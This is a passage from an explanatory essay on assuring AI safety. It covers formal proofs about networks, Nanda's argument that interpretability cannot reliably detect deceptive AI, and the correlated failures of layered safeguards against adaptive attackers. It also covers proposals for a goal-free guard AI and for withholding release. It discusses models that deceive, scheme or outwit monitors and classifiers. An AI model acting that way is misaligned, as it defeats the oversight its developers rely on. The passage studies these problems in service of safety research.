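Later work has used these proofs partly to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) names two follow-up studies and recommends the method. Its reason is that a shorter proof with a tighter bound indicates a simpler and more accurate explanation. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of typical behaviour, which might avoid the compounding errors but would no longer cover every attack. AI systems can now write long proofs that a computer can check, as the work on the exponential time hypothesis showed. They might do much of the work of devising proofs about networks, but they would face the same compounding errors.

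### What to do without a proof

One answer is to keep working towards a complete understanding of models. Amodei's hope of blocking jailbreaks systematically depends on getting close to one, and the neuron audits of October 2026 have made that seem more achievable to some researchers. The proofs by Gross and colleagues partly support this approach, since better explanations led to better guarantees. They also show how demanding it is, because leaving even a small part of a model unexplained can ruin a proof.

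Nanda doubts that this research will succeed in time. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) argues that no current line of research will produce highly reliable ways to check whether a superintelligent system is safe. Interpretability methods make errors, researchers have no known right answers to compare the results with, and failing to find deception doesn't prove its absence. A sufficiently intelligent system could also outwit black-box methods. Nanda therefore recommends combining several imperfect safeguards, including interpretability. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he calls linear probes boring but effective.

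A portfolio of safeguards helps less when the safeguards miss the same attacks. Three safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks would together let through 1 in 1,000 if their failures were independent, but 1 in 10 if they all missed the same ones. An adaptive attacker looks for attacks that all three miss, so 1 in 1,000 is too optimistic.

Some critics think Nanda still gives interpretability too much credit. In a reply on the Alignment Forum to his essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, one commenter argues that interpretability is a worse target for research because it doesn't obviously help with two things a developer may need to do: convince other people that a model is deceptive, or use a model already known to be scheming. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* had earlier argued that other methods are probably better for most of interpretability's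 goals, especially countering deception. Another commenter on Nanda's essay worries that people who trusted a detector that was right 99.999% of the time might hand over oversight in ways that cause new failures.

These criticisms are strongest against using interpretability as public proof and weaker against using it as an additional check, because Anthropic's probe and text classifier made different mistakes and worked better together.

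Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed that a trustworthy AI system without goals of its own should guard a more powerful one. Ball and colleagues object that a weaker guard can't reliably filter prompts, and that a guard of equal ability would make the untrusted system unnecessary. But the proposed guard explains and predicts without acting, so people might still want the untrusted system to carry out tasks.

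A third position is that developers should hold back a system until they can show it is safe. Hubinger's overseer follows this rule by rejecting opaque models. The case for holding back is weaker for a model that can do little damage and strongest when one failure could be catastrophic, because several imperfect safeguards might all fail at once.

A demand for proof, taken literally, would rule out every current chatbot. People who want to withhold systems from release therefore have to choose a lower standard of evidence, such as a set number of hours of expert attack without a serious failure. A model could meet that standard and still have a dangerous fault.
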